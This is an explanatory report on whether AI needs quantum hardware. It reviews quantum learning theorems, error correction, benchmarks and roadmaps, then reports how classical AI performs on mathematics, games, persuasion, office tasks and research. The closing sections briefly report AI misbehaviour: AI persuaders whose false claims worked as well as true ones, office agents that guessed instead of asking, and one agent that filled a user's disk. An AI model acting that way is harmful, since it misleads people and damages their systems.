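Training also takes a lot of computation for other reasons. Quantum circuits can get stuck at settings that are far from the best but that no small change improves. In a classical network, passing the error backwards through the layers once is enough to calculate how to adjust every weight, but quantum mechanics prevents an equivalent shortcut. The standard method needs two circuit evaluations for each angle, so a circuit with a trillion angles would need two trillion evaluations for a single adjustment, each requiring many measurements.

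A classical program can sometimes replace a quantum circuit without simulating it. Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues note in *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions* (2025) that each setting of a circuit's angles produces a function from inputs to outputs. A classical model may be able to represent all those functions even if nobody can efficiently tell which function belongs to which setting. Developers could then train the classical model directly. Other circuits produce functions that probably have no compact classical description, so these circuits could still offer an advantage, though Masot-Llima and colleagues do not claim to have found a practical advantage.

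Kerenidis, of the company Quantum Signals, says he has designed a circuit that is both trainable and hard to simulate. It moves k particles among n positions, and the variance of its training signals shrinks only in proportion to k³/n⁵. The best known classical simulation takes time exponential in k. For 100 particles, each answer takes about 10¹⁵ operations, or about a second on an H100. For 120 particles, he calculates that even an exascale supercomputer, which does about 10¹⁸ operations per second, would need more than a second per answer.

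Training the circuit would still take many measurements. With 100 particles (k) and 1,000 positions (n), k³/n⁵ is 10⁻⁹. If the constant in the formula is close to 1, a typical training signal would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and detecting it would take about a billion measurements. Being hard to simulate also doesn't make a circuit good at learning. Kerenidis acknowledges that only tests on real data and hardware can show whether its functions are useful.

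Tests with small circuits have been discouraging so far. Pere compared quantum and classical models on 27 datasets and found that the quantum models performed no better than chance in 81.5% of the comparisons. The results also depended heavily on which classical model was used for comparison. One family of quantum set-ups beat logistic regression, a simple linear method, in 17% of cases, but the best of six standard classical models in only 1%.

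This is partly because Pere had to compress the data to fit a few qubits, which removed much of the structure that a more powerful model could have used. He also built an artificial dataset with a known quantum pattern. A measurement designed for that pattern did much better than the classical models, while general-purpose quantum models that had to learn it performed close to chance. The study therefore doesn't rule out an advantage for larger quantum computers, but it shows how easily comparison with a weak classical model can make a quantum model seem to have one.

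### Learning from data too large to store

The strongest positive result for classical data concerns memory. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, prove that a small quantum computer can learn from a stream of ordinary data when a classical machine would need to be vastly larger to do the same. Several of the researchers, including Neven, work at Google's quantum laboratory. The paper's method, quantum oracle sketching, does not use QRAM. The researchers object that the classical equipment needed to run a QRAM could often solve the problem by itself.

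In the simplest version, each of N items has a label of 0 or 1. The machine receives M randomly chosen items with their labels, one at a time. It holds a superposition of all N items, in which each item's amplitude is a complex number with a size and an angle. Whenever an item with label 1 arrives, the machine rotates that item's amplitude by πN/M and discards the sample.

Each item arrives about M/N times, so the rotations for each item labelled 1 add up to about π, which reverses the sign of its amplitude. With 1,000 items and 100,000 samples, for example, each rotation is π/100 and each item arrives about 100 times. Grover's algorithm and many others use this sign reversal to access their data.

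Samples that arrive at random could easily ruin a superposition, but each sample affects only its own item's amplitude, which keeps the error to about N/M. If the rotations interfered with one another, the error would be about N²/M, and the method would need too many samples to keep its advantage. For a fixed error, an algorithm that consults the data Q times needs a number of samples proportional to NQ², and Zhao and colleagues prove that this scaling is the best possible.

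They extend the method from labels to lists and tables of numbers, so the quantum computer can run linear algebra algorithms on the data. They then measure many copies of the result and use the outcomes to build a small classical model, which an ordinary computer can then use to make all the predictions.

Zhao and colleagues prove a quantum advantage for three tasks: estimating a property of the solution to a system of linear equations, sorting items into two classes with a linear rule, and principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most. For equations with N unknowns, the quantum computer needs about N samples and a memory that grows only as a power of log N. No classical machine with a memory of about N⁰·⁹⁹ can do the task with the same number of samples. The other two tasks have similar limits, which depend on the number of features describing each item.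 If the data keep changing while the underlying rule stays the same, a classical machine with too little memory needs more than polynomially many samples.

The proof uses problems in which each useful piece of information is scattered over a block of N samples. To recover it, a machine must carry information in its memory from one block to the next. A machine with S bits of memory that receives M samples, or M/N blocks, can carry at most about S × M/N bits in total. If a classical machine must extract K bits of information to find the answer, then M × S must be at least about N × K. A quantum computer that consults the data only a few times needs about N samples. A classical machine with the same number of samples needs about K bits of memory, and K can be almost as large as N.

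This argument is based on the amount of information, not the number of computing steps, so it holds even if the classical machine has unlimited time. It would also hold if BPP and BQP were equal, which would remove the exponential speed-up for factoring. It doesn't contradict Holevo's limit on storing bits in qubits, because the quantum computer keeps only what it needs to answer a particular kind of question.

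Zhao and colleagues also estimated the advantage on real data. One test sorted film reviews from IMDb, and another analysed which genes were active in individual blood cells. They calculated that fewer than 60 logical qubits would match classical methods that store 10,000 to a million times as many numbers. They predicted this performance from the mathematical guarantees of their algorithms, without running them on a quantum computer or simulating the full circuits.

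A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up about 240 megabytes at 4 bytes each, less than a phone's memory. The comparison counts one logical qubit as equal to one stored number, although a logical qubit is far harder to build. Zhao and colleagues tested against general-purpose classical methods and left comparisons with specialised ones to future work. Their proof shows that some datasets require a large classical memory, but it doesn't show that datasets of film reviews or blood cells do.

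Zhao and colleagues also concede that a classical machine with enough memory for the whole dataset has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice. They suggest that a few hundred logical qubits could outperform extremely large classical systems, but this leaves out the time needed to read the data. If each of Colossus's 200,000 chips has at least 80 gigabytes of memory, as an H100 does, together the chips can hold about 4 × 10¹⁵ numbers. A data stream too large for that memory would contain more than 4 × 10¹⁵ samples, and a quantum computer reading a million samples per second would need more than a century to process them. Zhao and colleagues think that parallel processing might shorten this time dramatically.

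Kerenidis accepts the result and says it establishes machine learning on classical data as a concrete area of quantum advantage. That is a fair description of a theorem about memory. But quantum hardware would be necessary for AI in practice only if human-level learning also depended on data streams that no classical machine could store or usefully condense, and the proof doesn't address this.

### Learning from quantum experiments

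Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data are quantum states. Fully determining an unknown state of n qubits generally requires at least about 4ⁿ copies of it, or about 10³⁰ copies for 50 qubits, because each measurement reveals little about the state and disturbs it.

Scientists often need much less than a complete description of a quantum state. In the method of classical shadows, they measure each copy of the state in a randomly chosen way, and a classical computer does the learning by combining the results. A formula from Chang and Cerezo implies that if each property involves only two qubits, about 17,000 copies are enough to estimate a million properties with a 99% chance that every estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. The number of copies needed does not depend on how many qubits the whole system has.

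For some other properties, a quantum computer is much better because it can store several copies of a quantum state and measure them together. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues, including researchers at Google, demonstrated this in 2022 on an existing, error-prone quantum processor. Spiropulu and Neven stress that the quantum computer needs exponentially fewer examples because of a limit on information, so no better classical algorithm could close the gap. Engineers still need quantum sensors that can pass their states to a quantum computer without measuring them first before they can use this advantage outside a demonstration.

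Chang and Cerezo consider learning from quantum data the field's clearest practical success, and say that laboratories already use some of its methods every day. An AI that does physics research might well benefit from the equipment for these methods, but a classical AI could operate it, as human physicists do.

### Language, planning and general reasoning

None of these results shows a quantum speed-up for writing, planning or general reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' test with film reviews comes closest to language, but it uses a linear rule that adds up scores for the words in a review. This is far simpler than the conversation and programming that language models already do on classical chips. The researchers mention predicting the next word in a sentence as an example of what a machine might learn from a data stream, but their theorems don't cover it.

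Spiropulu and Neven suggest that quantum links could help language models more directly, by relieving a communication bottleneck in training. Google trains Gemini in several distant data centres, which have to exchange a great deal of information. For some problems, sending quantum states instead of bits would require exponentially less communication. Relieving the bottleneck would make training easier but would not change what the finished model can do. Spiropulu and Neven also say that nobody has yet established a practical quantum advantage for systems that generate images and video.

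Planning can get a quadratic speedup from Grover's algorithm, plus whatever quantum computers can add in optimisation. Spiropulu and Neven's suggestion about chess and Go relies on better optimisation, but they do not estimate how much stronger a quantum player would be.

A general limit also applies to how much quantum data can help with learning. A hypothetical device could supply a superposition of all possible examples with their labels, instead of one random example at a time. Chang and Cerezo cite a proof that such a device would reduce the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor if the learner can assume nothing about how the examples are distributed. Larger gains require special assumptions about the data or the pattern being learned.

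The largest known gains of this kind come from tasks that researchers designed around cryptographic problems. In one, the correct label for a number depends on its discrete logarithm, and calculating discrete logarithms is believed to be as impractical for classical computers as factoring large numbers. A quantum computer can learn to label the numbers accurately, but a classical computer or a person can do no better than guess unless someone finds a fast classical method for calculating discrete logarithms.

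## Whether quantum machines can be large and fast enough

A quantum algorithm helps only if a machine can run it quickly and almost without error. Today's quantum computers usually fail after a few hundred to a few thousand operations. Error correction makes them more reliable, but it takes many extra qubits and slows down every operation. This overhead can cancel out a modest speed-up on any problem small enough to finish in a reasonable time.

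### Quantum hardware in late 2026

Google and IBM make their qubits from superconducting circuits cooled almost to absolute zero. Quantinuum uses electrically charged barium atoms (ions) and moves them so that any two can interact. Superconducting qubits are much faster, but ion qubits have lower error rates.

In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026), Proctor, Hart and colleagues ran random circuits of increasing size on four machines to find the largest that each could complete reliably. Proctor works at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, but several of his co-authors work at Quantinuum. The last row of the table is the team's estimate of what it would take to calculate, in five days, an energy level of FeMoco, the cluster of atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia.

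| Machine | Qubits | Largest reliable circuit (operations) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105 physical | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 156 physical | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | 56 physical | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 physical | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with error correction | Up to 8 logical | 40 | 4.9 |
| Needed for FeMoco | About 1,460 logical | 340 million | 800 |

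Circuit size is a bigger obstacle than speed to the FeMoco calculation, which needs a circuit about 200,000 times as large as Helios can run. Willow and the IBM machine achieved their scores with only six of their qubits, because qubits on those chips interact directly only with their neighbours.

IBM's own figures are higher. In November, IBM (2026) said that its 120-qubit Nighthawk chip supports accurate computations with more than 7,500 operations and can produce 100,000 samples a second. Nighthawk is a different chip from the one in the table, and the two counts are based on different definitions of success. Users can also repeat a noisy circuit many times and extract an answer statistically. Proctor and colleagues estimate that Helios could handle about 20,000 operations this way, but with up to 10,000 times as many runs.

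The size of the largest circuit that runs reliably has doubled about every 1.4 years on Quantinuum's machines and every 2.1 years on IBM's. At those rates, qubits without error correction would not be good enough for problems like simulating FeMoco until 2050 to 2070, and Proctor and colleagues expect the growth to level off. Useful machines will therefore probably need error correction.

### Error correction and its overhead

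Reading the physical qubits that make up a logical qubit would destroy its superposition, so the machine only compares them in groups. The results show where an error has probably occurred without revealing the stored information. A classical program called a decoder then works out the correction.

Extra qubits also bring extra errors, so the method works only if the physical error rate p is below a threshold p_th. The logical error rate is then proportional to

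(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2),

where d is the code distance, a measure of how much redundancy the code has. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors. Each increase of 2 in the distance divides the logical error rate by p_th/p.

Google's Willow was the first chip to pass this test convincingly. El Cronista's *Así es la computadora más poderosa del mundo* reports that its error rate halved each time Google enlarged the grid of qubits, from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 and then to 7 × 7. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, October 2026) reports that each step up in code distance on Helios divided the error rate by about 12. At distances 3, 5 and 7, a stored logical qubit suffered about 550, 38 and 5 errors per million rounds of checking. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives 772 for Willow in comparable tests.

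The lowest figure comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. It is also for storage, not calculation. An operation on two logical qubits at distance 5 failed about 70 times per million. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) quotes Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech as saying it remains to be seen whether error rates stay as low in more complex operations.

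The distance-7 code stores one logical qubit in 37 ions and uses another 36 for the checks. Together these take up most of Helios. Other codes need fewer ions. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes a code that stores two logical qubits in 10 ions. Enlarging the code to 20 ions cut the error rate by a factor of 4.5.

Error correction also takes time. In Proctor and colleagues' tests, a simple error-correcting code slowed Helios from 303 operations a second to 4.9, and the largest circuit it could run reliably shrank from 1,504 operations to 40. The team chose this code for its simplicity, so more sophisticated codes should perform better.

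Some logical operations are much harder than others, but a quantum computer that used only the easy ones could not outperform a classical computer. The hard ones require qubits prepared in special "magic states". According to ETN's *Google kehittää kevyempää virheenkorjausta kvanttilaskentaan*, earlier estimates suggested that preparing these states could occupy up to 95% of a quantum computer's capacity.

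### Demonstrations of quantum advantage

Google's most extreme claim is that its Willow chip took under five minutes to do a calculation that would take a leading supercomputer 10²⁵ years. The task was to sample the output of random circuits. Engadget's *Google's Willow quantum chip breakthrough is hidden behind a questionable benchmark* points out that Google itself says this task has "no known real-world applications".

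Quantum Echoes, a calculation that Google announced in 2025, has a clearer purpose. It tracks how information spreads through a quantum system. Willow runs a sequence of operations, disturbs one qubit, runs the sequence backwards and measures how the disturbance has spread. Spiropulu and Neven write that researchers from Google and Berkeley have shown how such calculations can reveal the shapes of small organic molecules. They hope to extend the method to proteins. The comparison with classical supercomputers comes from Neven's own laboratory.

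Other claims also come from physics. Schwartz, in Quantum Computing Report, describes a simulation of interacting electrons that took a quantum computer 2 minutes and a classical program 100 hours. However, the simulation was so large that nobody could tell whether either answer was correct. IBM and its partners published several quantum advantage experiments in July 2026, and IBM has released the circuits so that others can try to match the results on classical computers.

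Challenges to claims that quantum computers have outperformed classical ones sometimes succeed. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report on a US government workshop, mentions a quantum simulation of a magnet that beat brute-force classical methods. Classical programs that made better use of the problem's structure later reproduced the results.

None of these demonstrations involved reasoning or learning from ordinary data. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that the first practical advantages will take between a million and a billion operations, and that broad use in chemistry, code-breaking and optimisation will take a billion to a trillion.

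### Why a better algorithm can still lose

Suppose a quantum algorithm solves a problem in N steps and the best classical one takes N², which is the kind of speed-up that Grover's search offers. If the two computers perform r_q and r_c steps a second, they take N/r_q and N²/r_c seconds. These times are equal when N = r_c/r_q, and each computer then takes

T = r_c/r_q² seconds.

The classical computer wins on anything smaller, so the quantum computer is useful only for jobs that take it longer than T.

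Suppose the classical computer does 10⁹ steps a second and the quantum computer does 10, about twice the measured rate for Helios with error correction. They break even after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. If a thousand classical processors share the work, the break-even time rises to about 317 years. A thousand quantum computers would help much less, because dividing a search among them makes it only about 32 times faster.

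Because r_q is squared in the formula, faster quantum hardware greatly shortens the break-even time. At 1,000 quantum steps a second, it falls to 17 minutes against one processor and 12 days against a thousand. Slow hardware matters much less when the speed-up is exponential. If the classical work doubles with each added particle, about 27 more particles make up for a quantum computer that is a hundred million times slower.

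### Two studies of realistic machines

Babbush, McClean, Neven and colleagues did this calculation for a machine that Google might build in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2021). They assumed superconducting qubits, a code distance of about 30 and one microsecond for each round of checks. Under these assumptions, a Toffoli gate, the quantum counterpart of an ordinary logic gate, takes about 170 microseconds. A classical processor completes a cycle in a third of a nanosecond, about 500,000 times faster.

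Even with a very simple subroutine of only 100 Toffoli gates, a quadratic speed-up would take 2.4 hours to break even with one classical processor and about a year with 3,000. The estimates also cover simulated annealing, a standard optimisation method that searches by making random changes. The cubic and quartic rows give results for a hypothetical larger speed-up of this method, in which the classical computer needs N³ or N⁴ steps.

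| Speed-up | Break-even with one processor | With the work of 1,000 | With the work of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) makes more favorable assumptions about the quantum computer. Its hypothetical machine has 10,000 logical qubits that can all operate at once and interact in any pairing, with each operation taking 10 microseconds. The paper compares this machine with a single classical chip similar to Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020.

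Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes this quantum computer 200 steps and about 470 qubits, including the space for preparing magic states. It therefore has room for 21 multipliers, which together do about 10,500 multiplications a second, compared with 195 trillion for the A100.

Hoefler and colleagues then asked how complicated a function the quantum computer could evaluate at each step of an algorithm and still beat a purpose-built classical chip within a million seconds, or about 12 days. With a quadratic speed-up, the function could not include even one multiplication (the limit was 0.2). A cubic speed-up would allow 45,800 multiplications and a quartic one 2.8 million. A quadratic speed-up would allow several thousand if the classical chip could do only one operation at a time, but the researchers call that case extremely unrealistic.

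Loading data is another bottleneck. The hypothetical quantum computer reads a billion bits a second, a ten-thousandth of the classical chip's rate, so it takes more than two hours to load a terabyte, while the chip takes less than a second. Hoefler and colleagues conclude, as Aaronson does, that slow loading can cancel even an exponential speed-up in linear algebra. They think a working QRAM would not avoid this problem, because it would need error correction too.

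They therefore expect quantum computers to be practical for large calculations on small amounts of data, especially in chemistry and materials science. They list many current quantum methods for training machine learning models as likely dead ends. Both studies came mainly from researchers at Google and Microsoft, which develop quantum computers and had no commercial reason to understate what the machines could do.

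### What later work has changed

Most later studies of particular algorithms have reached similar conclusions. *Solving quadratic binary optimization problems using quantum SDP methods* (2025) found that, without parallel operations, one optimisation method would need gates that take less than 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to match an ordinary computer. The fastest quantum gate on record takes several nanoseconds. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) found that a method based on quantum random walks would overtake the competing classical method only after running for about 1,000 years, even under optimistic assumptions about hardware.

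*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which Babbush and Troyer co-wrote, is meant to help experts in other fields find uses for quantum computers. It includes only problems with good evidence of a speed-up greater than quadratic, and it leaves out advantages in processing data streams, the kind that Zhao and colleagues proved for machine learning.

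One assumption from 2021 looks too pessimistic today. *The Fast for the Curious* (2025) reports that preparing a magic state now takes about as few resources as an easy logical operation, and it recommends running more operations in parallel. Babbush and colleagues calculated that making Toffoli gates 100 times faster would reduce the 880 years for simulated annealing to 32 days. Against a million processors, the figure would still be about 88 years. *The Fast for the Curious* also predicts that quantum computers will remain much slower per operation than classical ones.

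Estimates of the number of qubits needed have also fallen. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. By 2025, Gidney had reduced this to fewer than a million qubits running for about five days. Both estimates are for machines that don't exist yet, and the second needs fewer qubits partly because it allows more time.

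Experiments support some of the assumed improvements. In October 2026, Google reported a new way to prepare magic states on its Willow chip that reduced their errors about 40-fold. Only about 8% of attempts passed all the checks, according to PSM's *Google у 40 разів скоротила помилки під час створення квантових станів*. Google has not yet shown how many qubits the method would save in a full machine.

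Quantinuum estimates that 100 logical qubits would take about 30,000 ions, while a superconducting machine would need about 900,000 physical qubits, according to UA.News' *Quantinuum claims quantum error correction record*. The Vanguard USA gives the target error rate as one in a trillion. If each increase in code distance continued to divide errors by 12, a distance of about 19 would nearly reach this target. The 100 logical qubits would then need roughly 27,000 ions to hold the data, or 54,000 in total if error checks used extra ions in the same proportion as on Helios.

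Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia said in a statement from Quantinuum (2026) that a scaled-up version of Helios could reach useful reliability with fewer than a million physical qubits. He did not take part in the Helios study, but he co-wrote the benchmark study with Quantinuum's researchers.

AI can help with decoding. Lavasani and colleagues trained two neural networks on simulated errors, and both were fast enough to keep up with Helios. At distance 5, one network failed in 37 of 21,600 runs and the other in 29, compared with 18 for a conventional decoder that could also keep up. So the networks are practical, but this experiment does not show that AI decodes better than ordinary algorithms. In December, Quantinuum (2026) announced that it had used Nvidia GPUs to correct errors during a live calculation. A large quantum computer will probably need many classical chips of its own.

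### Claims about power use

IBM's Jerry Chow compared a quantum computer's megawatts with an AI data centre's gigawatts, and Hoefler and colleagues' estimates help to test that comparison. If their quantum computer used one megawatt, each multiplication would take about 95 joules. An H100 uses less than a trillionth of a joule per operation, so the quantum computer would save energy only if its algorithm needed about 10¹⁴ times fewer operations. An exponential speed-up could achieve that, but a quadratic one would do so only for enormous problems. Babbush and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold for energy as well as time.

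The Australian company SQC says its hardware uses less than a tenth of the power of a rack of GPUs, according to Hindustan Times. Its chips act as a "reservoir", a physical system that responds to data in complicated ways, rather than as general-purpose quantum computers. A classical program then learns from those responses, which can be easier than learning from the original data.

IBM's and SQC's figures come from the companies. Proctor and colleagues' benchmark can't confirm either claim because it measures the size and speed of computations but not the energy they use.

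### Roadmaps to 2033

IBM and Quantinuum both plan to have large error-corrected machines by 2029. The table also includes a target that the US Department of Energy has set for a competition.

| Date | Machine or target | Logical qubits | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2028 | US Department of Energy target | 100 | 100,000 hard operations |
| 2029 | IBM Starling | 200 | 100 million |
| 2029 | Quantinuum Apollo | Hundreds | Not stated |
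| 2033 | IBM Blue Jay, as IBM announced it in 2025 | 2,000 | 1 billion |

The figures for Starling come from Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra, el procesador cuántico*, and those for Apollo come from Jacobs's *Quantinuum unveils Helios, claims a massive leap toward practical quantum computing*. IBM's next step is Kookaburra, a chip that combines error-corrected memory with a unit that processes the stored information. The company also plans to link two chips into a machine with 1,040 programmable qubits in 2027.

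IBM (2026) announced jointly with Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the chipmaker AMD that its experiments had reached 70 logical qubits and 438 hard operations. Meeting the Department of Energy's target would require increasing the number of hard operations about 230-fold within roughly two years.

Starling would still be too small for the FeMoco calculation, which needs about a billion Toffoli gates. Blue Jay would have enough logical qubits and might be able to run enough operations. But no machine in the table comes close to the 10,000 logical qubits that Hoefler and colleagues assumed, and even their machine would not make quadratic speed-ups practical.

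*Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) describes forecasts based on company roadmaps as somewhat optimistic. It notes that Google researchers have mentioned the mid-2030s as a possible date for factoring a 2,048-bit number, while a 2020 study concluded that this was unlikely before 2039. Factoring would become practical almost as soon as a large enough machine existed. The date for search depends much more on how quickly quantum hardware speeds up relative to classical chips.

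## What AI on ordinary chips has achieved against humans

Quantum computers large enough to help with AI are years away at best, but AI on classical chips already competes with people at mathematics, persuasion and office work. Its performance on these tasks is the most direct test of whether it needs different hardware.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own TPUs, according to the model card. Anthropic wrote in October 2025 that it uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs for its Claude models. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it trained and ran GPT-5.3-Codex on Nvidia GPUs. No existing quantum computer could do this work, because a language model carries out billions of operations for every word it writes, far more than today's quantum computers can complete reliably.

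### Research-level mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September, according to the news site QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98% and says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems.

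OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4. The model solved 25% of those and 55% of the ones Epoch had withheld, so access doesn't seem to have helped it. That check used an older model and an older set of problems.

The score has no direct human counterpart. The problems come from many branches of mathematics, and an expert in one branch may struggle even to understand a problem from another. Astra therefore almost certainly beats any single mathematician across the whole set. It may not beat specialists in their own fields, since the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers. Mathematicians also do more than solve problems posed by others.

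### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a player can learn something new. Its turn-based games have no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things. The best AI score at its launch in March 2026 was 0.50%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what is kept in the model's memory.

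*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, explains the difference. In the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations. The higher score, from the second harness, is arguably better for a comparison with people, because they don't lose their train of thought between moves.

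ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions to learn the games even after AI could finish them. Astra has overtaken the typical player by this measure, but the comparison doesn't show how it would do against the best players.

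### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The AI models included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. The table shows how much further AI moved opinions than each group of people did.

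| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Had outperformed most of 1,154 competitors | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research, on topics they had chosen | 4.6 |

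The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI's lead, measured within each study, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI without these limits wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits reduced the number of checkable factual claims in the AI's conversations from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The AI's lead over experts therefore seems to come largely from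 producing text quickly, which ordinary chips already do.

AI also did better when money was at stake. In another experiment, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also strangers paid to chat by text, so the experiments don't show that AI would beat a trusted friend or a good speaker in person.

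### Long tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing by itself. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its current collection has too few tasks of that length.

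Results for ordinary office work are much worse. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, contains 108 computer tasks that typically take a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, to file an expense claim, an AI agent (a program that operates a computer by itself) must follow the company's rules, gather receipts from emails and a bank account, and find the employee's details in an old report. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

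Epoch AI counts a task as complete only if the result passes every check, and each task has 27 checks on average. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the original tests, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average score of 54.8% with partial credit. None of the models in the researchers' comparison completed any task that takes people longer than 163 minutes.

The agents could click buttons and write code well enough. They failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes. Some also did damage. One agent saw that a computer had 398 megabytes of disk space left, then filled the disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio.

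Newer agents do better, but it is unclear by how much. The website Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a full-completion rate of 41.7%, but Anthropic reported that result itself and had modified some of the tasks and the grading. Simular, a company that helped create the benchmark, reports 28% for its own agent.

Failed tasks raise the cost of each finished one. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 per finished task. Simular's agent cost $15.70 per task, or about $56 per finished task. The $56 is less than the roughly $80 that a person earning $50 an hour would cost for 1.6 hours of work, but it leaves out the cost of finding out which quarter of the tasks the agent did correctly.

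AI companies have reported much larger projects. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and an installer. This is Anthropic's own account of a single project, so it shows that the model can sometimes complete such a project but not how often it would succeed.

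Professional work in other fields remains difficult for AI models. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. Later in November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first but rated it poor at software engineering. Measuring how far these models are from a competent professional would require human scores on the same tasks.

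### Original research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can answer a research question when nobody has specified what a good answer looks like. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented GPUs for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

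The agents handled the engineering well enough to review the literature, repair faulty GPU set-ups and run hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they abandoned promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of trying a new approach, and both stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

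Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw similar failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The team discloses that some of its leading members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Stronger models have appeared since, and the team plans to test some of them.

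### Whether these systems are generally intelligent

OpenAI declared that the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had begun, based on Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

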